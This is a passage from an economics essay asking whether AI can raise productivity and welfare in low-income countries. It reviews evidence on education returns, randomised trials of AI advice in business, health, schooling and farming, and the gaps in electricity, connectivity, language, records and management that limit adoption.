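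India's service exports don't fit this pattern well. They required years of training, and much of the gain went to foreign clients and to Indians who were already well educated. Yet of the four cases, they most clearly moved people into knowledge work. The tools that anyone could use improved the lives people already had, but the technology that changed the kind of work they did required training. Björkegren hopes autonomous AI could change people's work and still be usable by anyone, but there is no clear precedent for that.

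### Tools that needed someone else's judgement

The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these earlier technologies relied on human judgement. The Green Revolution made good judgement more valuable. Countries with few educated people were at a disadvantage every time.

A model by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how large that disadvantage could be. In it, a country far behind the leaders can grow quickly by copying them, since copying is easier than inventing. Its growth slows as it catches up and has less left to copy. Eventually every country grows at the same rate, but each stays at its own distance behind the leaders. That distance depends on absorptive capacity, the ability to take in and use new techniques, which comes largely from education and good management.

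To use most past technologies, a country needed its own absorptive capacity. AI might supply some of it, for instance by explaining how to maintain a pump, adapt a foreign machine or keep proper accounts. If it did so reliably, the model would predict a lasting rise in the country's relative income, not just a short burst of growth. AI could also help people make more use of technologies that arrived long ago but are still used little, such as fertiliser and computers. These possibilities are the best reason to think the record of the past two centuries is too pessimistic a guide to AI's effects.

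The same model also gives a reason for doubt, because companies design new technologies for the customers who pay most, and the results often suit poor countries badly. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this problem inappropriate technology. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that AI is "more context-specific" than electricity or the internet. For example, medical advice written for a London hospital may be useless or dangerous in Lilongwe.

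Countries that sell services may also fare worse with AI than they did with earlier technologies. Cables and satellites raised demand for Indian graduates because the work still needed a person, and the links let that person work from Bangalore. AI that can exercise judgement removes that need, at least for routine tasks.

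## Whether expertise is the missing ingredient

AI that supplies expertise makes a large difference only where expertise is the binding constraint. To test whether it is, economists have compared what educated people earn in rich and poor countries, and have run trials to measure the effects of giving people expert advice.

### What employers pay for education

If employers in poor countries badly needed expertise, an extra year of education should raise earnings far more there than in rich countries. *Returns to investment in education*, a review by Psacharopoulos and Patrinos of 1,120 estimates from 139 countries, found an average return of about 9% for each year of schooling. The average for low-income countries was barely higher, at 9.3%, according to a World Bank summary of the review. If each year of a four-year degree raised pay by these averages, a graduate would earn 43% more than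 someone who stopped after school in a low-income country, compared with 41% more worldwide.

Simple comparisons like these can mislead, because people who stay in education differ from those who leave. *Causal returns to education*, by Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, therefore collects estimates from 54 countries, including many for people whose schooling changed because of a policy. The average return in those studies was about 10%, and the method changed the estimates most in low- and middle-income countries. But people whom a policy keeps in school may gain more from it than others would. Even a 10% return is far below what a desperate shortage would produce.

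Emigration hides some of the value of education, because the graduates who would have earned most may have left before anyone surveyed them. But some of those who stay work for foreign clients, and their salaries raise the average without showing that local employers have much use for their skills.

The pattern is different in large firms. *The Missing Middle Managers*, by Hjort, Malmberg and Schoellman, uses a consulting company's pay records for more than 300,000 workers in 146 countries. In the poorest tenth of countries, these firms paid managers and business professionals about $18,000 a year, or 9.7 times the country's output per worker. In the richest tenth, they paid 0.8 times output per worker. An accounts assistant, who ranks between a bookkeeper and a certified accountant, earned $21,000 in Chad, about six times output per worker, and $57,000 in the United States, about half of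 output per worker.

National surveys don't show this because they mostly cover small, traditional businesses, where a manager often does much the same work as everyone else. Hjort and colleagues estimate that the high cost of managers discourages modern firms in developing countries as much as a 23% tax on their output would. They also point out that unreliable electricity, scarce credit and trade barriers should lower managers' pay by making firms want fewer of them. High pay therefore suggests that skilled people are scarce.

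The pay records end in 2015, and three quarters of them come from multinationals, although large domestic firms showed the same pattern. Cleaners, guards and drivers at these firms also earned 2.5 times output per worker in the poorest countries. Part of the gap therefore exists because big firms pay everyone more, but managers' pay was much further above the norm.

### Why a shortage might not show up in pay

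Björkegren explains the modest return to a degree by suggesting that poorer economies, with their many tiny firms, may not be organised to use much decision-making. He cites *Economic Development According to Chandler* (Engbom, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025), but its results suggest that the shortage of skills is a large part of why the firms are so small. Large firms need managers, accountants and clerks to coordinate their work. Where few people have the education for these jobs, firms stay small and therefore need few professionals.

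In a 2024 draft, Engbom and colleagues reported that about 90% of university-educated workers have white-collar jobs, in poor countries as well as rich ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor economies have no use for graduates, although the figure excludes unemployed graduates.

Their model also shows how skills can be scarce without earning much extra pay. When there are more educated people, business owners hand more tasks to professionals and their firms grow, so demand for graduates rises along with supply. When the researchers gave middle-income countries in the model the education levels of rich ones, relative wages hardly changed, but firms worked very differently. In the 2025 version, skills explain two thirds of the shift towards large firms as countries develop. The rest depends on the mix of industries and on removing other barriers to growth.

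Expertise can also be worth far more than anyone can pay for it. Parents who live on $2 a day may be able to give only a few cents to a doctor who saves their child's life. Where the government employs most doctors, their salaries depend on its health budget rather than on how many people they cure. Pay is therefore a poor guide to how much villages need doctors, though it is a reasonable guide to how much firms need accountants. Trials are more informative about the need for doctors.

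### Business advice from AI and from consultants

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya to receive either a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or a standard business guide. The published version reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. However, the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly before the trial perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

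If the two groups were equal in size, those figures would average to a gain of about 2.5%, too small for a trial like this to detect. The difference between the groups is better established than the gain for the stronger businesses, which could be partly due to chance.

The weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions to the stronger ones and received advice that was no worse, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose the assistant suggests that a shopkeeper cut her prices, advertise and look for a cheaper supplier. If her margins are already thin, lower prices could bring in more customers and still leave her poorer, while a cheaper supplier would help. The trial suggests that the weaker entrepreneurs needed help judging which advice suited their business.

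This result is hard to reconcile with Ide and Talamàs's model, which predicts that AI advice benefits the least knowledgeable people most. It also differs from the American call-centre study, in which less skilled staff gained most. A customer's question about a bill usually has a correct answer that the company already knows, whereas nobody can look up whether a particular shop should cut its prices. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4 did, but that won't help much if the owner still picks the wrong suggestion.

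Human experts have done considerably better in larger firms. In a study published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free management consulting for large Indian textile firms. At 14 randomly chosen plants, the consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping staff fix them, for example by recording defects and tracking stock. Six other plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity at the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the others.

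Under Development uses this experiment to argue that good management is mostly tacit, meaning people learn it by doing, and that AI can therefore recommend a change but not carry it out. Yet Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not already adopted these practices. Many owners didn't know about them or didn't believe they would be profitable. Missing expertise was holding these firms back, but supplying it took months of work on the factory floor, and plants that received only the diagnosis changed far less.

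When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, although they were still better managed than the comparison plants. An AI system could keep reminding managers to record defects after the consultants left. But someone would still have to go onto the factory floor and persuade weavers and supervisors to change their habits.

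### AI advice in clinics

Many patients in Africa see health workers who have a three-year diploma and no doctor nearby to consult, so medicine looks like an easy case for AI advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which reads their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Penda developed AI Consult with OpenAI, whose staff took part in the study.

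It matters more whether patients recovered faster. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a newer version of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinicians to have access to it and 51 to work without it. The study enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

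Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, but the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The result was not statistically significant, and anything from 45% lower to 8% higher was plausible. In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

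There was little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and other quality checks. A rural government clinic might gain more.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious kind of warning, and considered its advice mostly or completely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of the cases. The experts thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of the cases.

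The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the computers. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Even a small medical benefit could therefore make the AI worthwhile, but researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions.

### Better notes or better care

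*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with studies that judge care from written records. In two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading an AI system's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and later rated both versions without being told which was which. Only the doctor's plan affected the patient's treatment.

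The health workers liked the AI and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. In 95% of cases, they thought it had helped them give better care, but the doctors saw little difference. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, while the number of useless tests rose by more than a quarter.

Academic doctors who had never met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them. The researchers chose these 59 mainly because the clinic's doctors had found serious problems in the original plans or large differences between the two versions. The table shows the approximate share of plans with any error.

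| Who rated the plans | Before AI advice | After AI advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Academic doctors, from the written notes | 63% | 48% |
| Clinic doctors, who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

The second change is not statistically significant. AI may make notes look more complete without improving care much, so the error reductions that Arora and Singhal reported may overstate the benefit to patients. But the academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking their pills.

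The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Kenya's weaker entrepreneurs faced a similar choice, since the people who most need advice may also find it hardest to tell when it is wrong.

Despite results like these, an experiment with human doctors suggests that some clinics do lack expertise. The Nigerian government posted a doctor for a year to randomly chosen public clinics that had relied on less trained staff. It sent other clinics an additional mid-level health worker, and a third group received nobody. Edward Okeke reported in 2023 that mortality fell in communities that received a doctor but not in those that received another mid-level worker.

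The AI in Kano could use only what the health worker had written down, whereas a doctor can examine a patient and notice swelling that nobody has mentioned. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded instead, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The tools in both AI trials date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may do better. An AI system that questioned patients itself and looked at photographs would depend less on the health worker's notes.

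### How few trials measure results

Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert searched the scientific literature for a World Bank background paper in March 2026 and identified 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 of these, about 0.2%, measured the causal effect of AI for frontline health workers in low-resource settings on patients' health or on the quantity, quality or cost of care.

The figure could mislead, because most of the other studies concerned hospitals, specialists or rich countries, and some of those may also have measured effects on patients. A fairer comparison is with the 57 studies that tested AI for frontline care with real patients and providers in low-resource settings. Of these, 17 (30%) measured effects on patients, which is still very few for a technology that governments are considering for whole health systems.

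### AI in place of an expert

Most of these trials test AI that assists a worker, who makes the final decision. The clearest examples of AI taking over an expert's task come from medical imaging. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists, so many X-rays there go unread or are read only after a long wait.

In Rwanda, researchers compared AI that checked photographs of diabetic patients' eyes on the spot with human specialists who sent their results later. Patients who received the immediate result were 30% more likely to go to the specialist they had been referred to, according to the World Bank. The AI did not have to be better than the human specialists, because its advantage was giving patients the answer while they were still at the clinic.

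The value of AI in tuberculosis screening depends heavily on what would be used without it. The World Bank cites an Indian government assessment of clinics in Maharashtra that found AI more accurate and cheaper than radiologists at reading chest X-rays. In Nigeria, screening camps added portable X-ray machines with AI to the usual questions about symptoms. The scans found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. The AI in Maharashtra replaced radiologists who were already reading X-rays, while in Nigeria the X-rays were a new expense.

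AI can also offer a service directly to people who would otherwise get none. In Mexico, a chatbot that guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy improved their mental health at low cost. This result is encouraging for places without therapists, but Mexico is an upper-middle-income country, and the exercises follow a fixed method that requires less judgement than treating a feverish child.

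The research organisation Rethink Priorities finds that much of the modelled value of diagnostic AI comes from seeing more patients rather than diagnosing each one more accurately. If so, AI is most valuable where the obstacle is a queue for a specialist, and less valuable where a health worker already sees every patient, as in Nairobi and Kano.

### When treatment is missing

Seeing more patients helps only if someone can treat them. Under Development gives the example of breast cancer, for which five-year survival is around 90% in the United States and 40% in South Africa. AI may be able to spot a tumour as well as a specialist can, but that does little for a woman who can't get chemotherapy or radiotherapy. A midwife can use AI with an ultrasound scanner to identify a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother may still need a surgeon and a blood transfusion nearby. Where hospitals have drugs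 and surgeons but patients arrive late, earlier detection could save many lives.

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians without AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure, a more ordinary condition, in 5.5% of the adults in whom the researchers looked for it, and 23.5% of those patients started treatment. The table applies these rates to 1,000 adults and compares two possible improvements.

| | Newly diagnosed | Start treatment |
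|---|---:|---:|
| As in the trial, without AI | 55 | 13 |
| Half as many diagnoses again | 82 | 19 |
| Same diagnoses, but 80% start treatment | 55 | 44 |

An AI tool that raised diagnoses by half would get six more people treated, while getting most diagnosed patients onto medicine would add 31. In the trial itself, AI raised neither diagnoses nor treatment. Not every untreated patient needed medicine immediately, because clinicians often want a second reading or try a change of diet first. But some patients probably couldn't afford a drug they would have to take for life, and better diagnosis wouldn't make it more affordable.

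Treatment is not always the problem, however. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Some of these people died because a clinic had no medicine and others because nobody recognised what was wrong, and AI could help only in the second case.

### Tutoring in Nigeria

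AI advice may work better in schools, because pupils can use an explanation straight away. Martín De Simone and colleagues randomly chose secondary-school students in Nigeria for a six-week after-school programme and compared them with students who did not attend. Participants practised English with an AI chatbot while teachers guided them.

The students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. On their ordinary end-of-term exam, which is the more convincing measure, they scored 0.21 higher. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.21 would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about eight places higher.)

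A gain of 0.21 standard deviations is about a year's worth of learning under the World Bank's rule of thumb, which equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in developing countries. The equivalent is that large partly because many students learn little in a normal year. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of additional hours of English with a teacher in the room. To do that, researchers would have to give another group the same hours without the chatbot.

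Other trials have found smaller effects on average. The World Bank's review of six studies in five countries, including Nigeria, put the average gain at 0.12 standard deviations, or a little over half a year of schooling. According to the review, early pilot studies tend to overstate what larger programmes achieve. In Ghana, the text-message tutor Rori raised mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, after researchers took away an unrestricted chatbot, the students who had used it did worse than classmates who had never had one, apparently because they had been using it to get answers. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the problem.

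Students in these schools seem to have lacked someone with time to answer their questions and correct their work. AI can do both cheaply, but the students still needed a teacher to keep them from using it as a shortcut.

### Advice and forecasts for farmers

For decades, governments have sent human advisers to farmers. Under Development cites a review of randomised trials which found that these programmes often raised farmers' knowledge and sometimes changed what they did. The effects on harvests and profits were inconsistent, often because farmers lacked credit or a market for a larger crop.

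Most of the impressive results for AI advisers come from weaker studies. According to the World Bank, farmers in several African countries who used an AI service called Virtual Agronomist harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who didn't. But farmers chose whether to join, so the users may already have been more skilled or better off. They may also have had more money for seed and fertiliser, and a lack of these limits other farmers.

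A randomised trial of a phone advice service for rice farmers in Odisha, India, gives more reliable evidence. The service improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, and its benefits were 9 to 15 times its cost. The service began in 2018 and added AI only later, so the result is probably better evidence about cheap phone advice in general than about AI.

The ratio looks large because the cost is so small. Advice by phone can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer per year, compared with $30–35 for visits from a human adviser. At $0.15, a ratio of 9 to 15 means that a farmer gains only about $1.35 to $2.25 a year. Across the seven million farmers who now use the service, the gain would total between $9 million and $16 million a year. Governments should welcome that return, but it would not make a poor farmer noticeably richer.

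Some of the most useful information for farmers couldn't come from any local expert. In Telangana, another Indian state, farmers must make many decisions before they know when the monsoon will begin. Fiona Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages there into three groups. One received a forecast of the monsoon's start well in advance, another received insurance, and the third received neither. Farmers who were told that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some inputs, while those who received good news spent more. Insurance encouraged farmers to invest but didn't change which crops they grew.

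The experiment used a forecast from a statistical method rather than a modern AI weather model, so it tests the value of a good forecast, not of AI itself. AI models can produce forecasts with far less computing power than traditional models, which could make them available to more countries. The Telangana farmers already knew what to plant in an early or a late season. With the forecast, they knew which to expect and could act on it without a loan or an adviser, even if only by planting less.

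### Better lives and faster growth

Most of the gains in these trials, like those from the cheap medical consultations discussed earlier, are in welfare and would barely show up in GDP. Nigerian communities that received a doctor had fewer deaths, which matters far more than any change in local output, and patients in Rwanda may keep their sight.

Tutoring could raise incomes, but slowly. If a year's worth of learning raised pay as much as a year of schooling does, a student in the Nigerian trial might eventually earn about 9% more. The gain would begin only when she started work, and it could be smaller if she forgot what she had learned or if AI had lowered the skill premium by then.

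The strongest evidence that a lack of expertise holds back growth comes from firms. If large factories produced 5% of a poor country's output and better management raised productivity in all of them by 17%, as it did at the Indian plants, the country's output would rise by about 0.85%. That is nearly twice the total gain from AI in the earlier example of a poor country with little office work, but it would still be a one-time increase.

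A country would gain much more if cheaper expertise allowed more large firms to exist. This looks possible because Engbom and colleagues found that skills explain most of the shift to large firms, and Hjort and colleagues found high salaries. A clothing maker with 15 employees might grow to 100 if AI could keep its accounts, plan production and manage its stock for a fraction of $21,000 a year. It would then hire many more people to sew, most of whom would need little schooling.

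Björkegren hopes for this kind of result, but the trials so far hardly test it. In most of them, shopkeepers, health workers and farmers get advice. A more direct test would offer growing firms an AI system that did the work of the accountant and production manager they can't afford, then count how many people the firms hired.

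## Electricity, devices, languages, records and management

A clothing maker that wants to use AI to keep its accounts and plan its production needs electricity, a computer or a good phone, an internet connection and a model that works in its staff's language. It also needs a record of what it buys and sells, and a manager willing to act on the results. None of these complements is getting cheaper as fast as AI, whose price is falling 13-fold every year.

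### How much people use AI

Exposure to AI is two to three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but use differs far more. In April 2025, about 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, a 36-fold gap. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries and 8 times as many as lower-middle-income ones. Both comparisons include only internet users, so a lack of internet access can't explain the gaps.

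ChatGPT is only one product, and people in China mostly use others. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use any generative AI. The estimate uses data from Microsoft's software, corrected for differences in devices and internet access. *微软报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives the second-quarter figures.

| | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
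|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. Use in the poorest countries is below the South's average. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI.

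Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who counts as a user. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Another major report put Kenya's AI use at 8.7%. The higher figure excludes people who are offline, and the survey may have attracted unusually keen internet users.

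Use of Anthropic's Claude follows income closely. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored about 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so Singapore's use per working-age person was about 23 times Nigeria's.

Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use were more likely to hand over a complete task, and less likely to work through it with the model or ask for an explanation, even after adjusting for each country's mix of tasks. This fits Björkegren's expectation that delegation suits countries with few knowledge workers, but the people delegating are probably knowledge workers themselves. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In middle-income countries,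 computing staff and teachers account for nearly three quarters of all AI use, according to Mahler and colleagues. Slow connections may also give people a practical reason to ask for everything at once.

### Where people drop out

Microsoft also reports how many people have electricity, internet access and basic digital skills. If each group is part of the one before it, these figures show at which steps the South loses potential AI users. The South's AI use was 15.4% in early 2026, and the last column shows what it would have been if the South had matched the North at that step alone.

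| | North | South | South's AI use if this step matched the North |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Have electricity | 98% | 89% | 17.0% |
| Of those, use the internet | 92% | 74% | 19.1% |
| Of those, have basic digital skills | 78% | 73% | 16.3% |
| Of those, use AI | 39% | 32% | 18.9% |

Connecting people who have electricity but no internet would do the most to narrow the gap in AI use. Almost as much of the gap comes from people who have electricity, internet access and basic skills but still don't use AI. Some of them may do work that AI hardly helps with, and others may speak a language it handles badly.

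The calculation is rough. It assumes that newly connected people would use AI as much as those already online, though they would probably be poorer and more rural. It also provides little information about low-income countries, where fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023, compared with 48% across the Global South.

### Power, phones and data

About half the people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Many can still charge a phone at a kiosk for a small fee, so they aren't entirely cut off from AI, but a clinic can't run an X-ray machine or a computer that way.

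If the electricity fails for half of each working day, a clinic that uses AI to review its records has to keep a paper system too. Staff then do some of the work twice, and may reasonably decide that paper alone is easier.

Mobile coverage is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Only 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live beyond the reach of mobile broadband, but another 60% live within range and don't use it, according to *Under Development*. New phone masts would not help most people who are offline. For the poorest fifth of the region's population, the cheapest internet-capable device costs about 99% of a month's income.

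Mobile data is expensive too. In low-income countries, the average person spends about 60% of their budget on food. Five gigabytes of data would cost more than 15% of the budget, or between a third and a half of what is left after food.

Asking AI a question by text takes little data, though. A short exchange uses a few kilobytes, so several questions a day would use a tiny fraction of five gigabytes. Photographs and video use far more. So for someone who already has a suitable phone, the price of data is a bigger obstacle to ordinary internet use than to using a text-based adviser.

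### Languages and local data

English accounts for nearly half of web addresses and an even larger share of the good text available for training AI. Models therefore tend to be worse in languages with little online text, which include most of those spoken mainly in poor countries.

When models improve in a language, more of its speakers seem to use them. On a test of school and professional knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 answered 70% of questions correctly in English but 50% in Japanese. By 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese on a harder version, slightly above its English score. AI use in Japan grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to the models' better Japanese, though new government policies may also have helped. Japan is rich and has a vast amount of text online, so the same may not happen in Malawi.

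In OpenAI's 2025 tests, GPT-5 answered about 90% of exam questions correctly in Hindi, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a Nigerian language. It made nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Hindi. The tests used carefully translated written questions, but a farmer who can't read needs AI that understands her dialect over a poor phone line and knows the local names of pests.

Language also affects cost, because companies charge by the token. OpenAI's older models split one sample sentence into 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 145 in Gujarati. GPT-4o, released in 2024, split it into 24, 31 and 33. At the same price per token, the cost of the Gujarati sentence fell from more than five times that of the English one to about 1.4 times. The remaining difference matters little when AI prices are falling so fast, and mistakes are a more serious problem.

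Models that read medical images show the same weakness, even though no language is involved. Under Development describes a tuberculosis model that spotted only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. The developers of a skin-disease app reported about 70% accuracy, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time. The app never identified a fungal infection, the most common condition in the sample.

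The X-ray software in Maharashtra outperformed radiologists, so such tools can still work in poor countries. But a health ministry can't know how well a tool will work until someone tests it on the country's own patients, which requires local images with reliable diagnoses.

### Work that leaves no record

Björkegren points out that AI can't act on information nobody has recorded. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, 5% kept patient records digitally, and more than half used paper.

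A single high blood pressure reading may mean only that a patient is nervous. An AI system could judge better with the readings from the past three visits, but those readings may be in a notebook at another clinic. Similarly, a shopkeeper who doesn't write down her sales can get general advice about stock from a chatbot, but not about which of her own goods to reorder.

Large firms have this problem too. Appel and colleagues found that businesses need to give a model the right background information before it can do complex work, and that some may first have to spend heavily on modernising their data. According to the World Bank, data quality and availability are the most common barriers to using AI in government, even though computerised information systems are widespread in countries at every income level.

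AI can create some of the digital records it needs. A model can turn a photographed ledger into a spreadsheet, or a nurse's spoken notes into a patient record. Countries with good paper records might therefore catch up quickly. But AI can't recover a sale that nobody wrote down, and some traders prefer not to keep records that a tax official could read.

### Firms that can act on the results

In the World Bank's surveys of firms in the United States and six developing countries, AI use varied little between countries among small firms but much more among larger ones.

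Management probably explains part of this pattern. A two-person shop in Lagos and one in Ohio can both ask a chatbot to write an advertisement without changing how they operate. A factory with 200 employees gains more by connecting AI to its orders, stock and payroll. That requires consistent data, technical staff and managers who can change people's jobs.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is larger for advanced applications. Differences in exposure explain only part of the lag. Firms that were already productive and innovative are more likely to adopt AI, but that doesn't prove that better management causes adoption, because productive firms also have more money to spend on it.

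Firms that don't use AI mainly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs. AI could help with the lack of knowledge, because an owner can ask a chatbot how to use AI. But some weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya received sound advice from AI and still acted on the wrong parts of it.

None of the six developing countries is low-income. In Burundi or Malawi, the gap among larger firms may matter less at first, because those countries have so few larger firms.

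### Why harm could come before benefit

Gmyrek and colleagues found that in 49 countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate are more likely to be online than workers whose jobs it could assist. Of the 442 million jobs in those countries that AI could assist, 67 million belong to people who are offline.

That share is only 15%, but it is far higher in some poor countries. AI could help shop assistants with stock and customer questions, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. By contrast, 72% of graduates in low-income countries whose jobs AI could automate are online.

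Suppose a low-income country has 10 million workers, and AI could automate just under 3% of their jobs and assist with about 12%. Suppose also that 72% of the workers whose jobs could be automated are online, but only 10% of those whose jobs AI could assist with.

| | Workers | Online |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI could automate the job | 300,000 | 216,000 |
| AI could assist the worker | 1,200,000 | 120,000 |

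Four times as many people could benefit from AI as could lose their jobs to it, but a larger share of those at risk are within its reach today. Many of the jobs at risk are also among the better ones in their countries. Clerical work helped women in today's rich countries get good jobs, and women in poorer countries could lose that route before many have used it.

The data for individual countries are weak. Gmyrek and colleagues report that only 10% of Mali's exposed workers are online, but also that 22% of workers in its richest fifth of households have internet access and a job AI could assist. If those households contain a fifth of all workers, they alone would bring the share of Mali's exposed workers who are online to more than a third.

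Household internet access is a poor measure of whether a job is at risk from AI. A bank can replace a clerk with AI even if the clerk has no internet at home, but not if the bank keeps its accounts on paper. Automating a job takes electricity, records and management, just as using AI to assist a worker does, and low wages give employers less reason to automate. The risk of early harm is therefore greatest where the employer is already modern or the customer is abroad, as in outsourcing.

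*AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, from the World Bank, covers 25 countries and predicts that AI's effects on jobs will be smaller and slower where electricity and internet access are poor. This is compatible with Gmyrek and colleagues' finding, because a country could lose few jobs to AI and still lose them before most of its people gain anything from it.

### Whether useful AI will attract power and networks

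Under Development argues that poor countries usually lack several things at once, so fixing one yields little and investors have no reason to start. It is answering the optimistic argument that these gaps will close because AI is so valuable. On that view, if a village could earn much more with AI but had no electricity, a company could make money by supplying it. The essay points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years and hundreds of millions of Africans still don't have it.

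A small calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose full use of AI would be worth $100 a year to each person in a district, and that it depends on five inputs, each measured from 0 to 1:

value = $100 × power × connection × language × records × management

If every input is at 0.5, the value is $100 × 0.5⁵, or about $3. Suppose raising any input to 1 costs $10 per person a year.

| Inputs raised to 1 | Value per person | Added by the latest improvement | Added if full use is worth $400 |
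|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $3.1 | | |
| One | $6.3 | $3.1 | $12.5 |
| Two | $12.5 | $6.3 | $25 |
| Three | $25 | $12.5 | $50 |
| Four | $50 | $25 | $100 |
| Five | $100 | $50 | $200 |

Together, the five improvements cost $50 and add about $97, so the district should make them all. But whoever goes first spends $10 to add only $3.1, so a power company would wait for the phone company, which would wait for somebody to digitise the records.

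Better AI can break this deadlock by making full use more valuable. If full use were worth $400, the first improvement would add $12.50 and pay for itself. That improvement breaks even when full use is worth $320, or $640 if an investor can collect only half of the value it creates. Countries that lack just one input don't have to wait for better AI. If the district had everything except adequate power, fixing the power would add $50 even at the lower value.

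By this reasoning, useful AI should attract investment first in middle-income countries, which have fewer shortages. The earlier figures for the Global South support this, since raising internet use to the North's level would by itself close nearly a third of the gap in AI use. In a low-income country with several severe shortages, the same improvement would probably achieve much less.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because electricity and phones have many uses besides AI, so no company has to justify a power line by AI alone. A technology can also lead people to supply what it needs. Mobile phones, for example, spread through areas without electricity partly because shopkeepers started charging them for a fee. But phones needed only a little power, and customers could pay for it in small amounts.

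The 140-year history of electricity is strong evidence that usefulness alone doesn't attract investment, because investors also need customers who can pay. AI has already attracted enormous investment in power supplies, but mostly for data centres in rich countries. A family that gains $12 a year from AI may still be unable to pay a $10 connection charge up front.

When several improvements are worth making only together, a government or development bank can pay for them without waiting for private investors to go first. Mission 300, a programme run by the World Bank and the African Development Bank, aims to connect 300 million people in Africa to electricity by 2030. Even if it meets that target, about half of the 600 million people who now lack power would still be without it, and the population is growing. The new connections would also have to be reliable enough for a clinic or workshop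 to depend on.

### Working around what is missing

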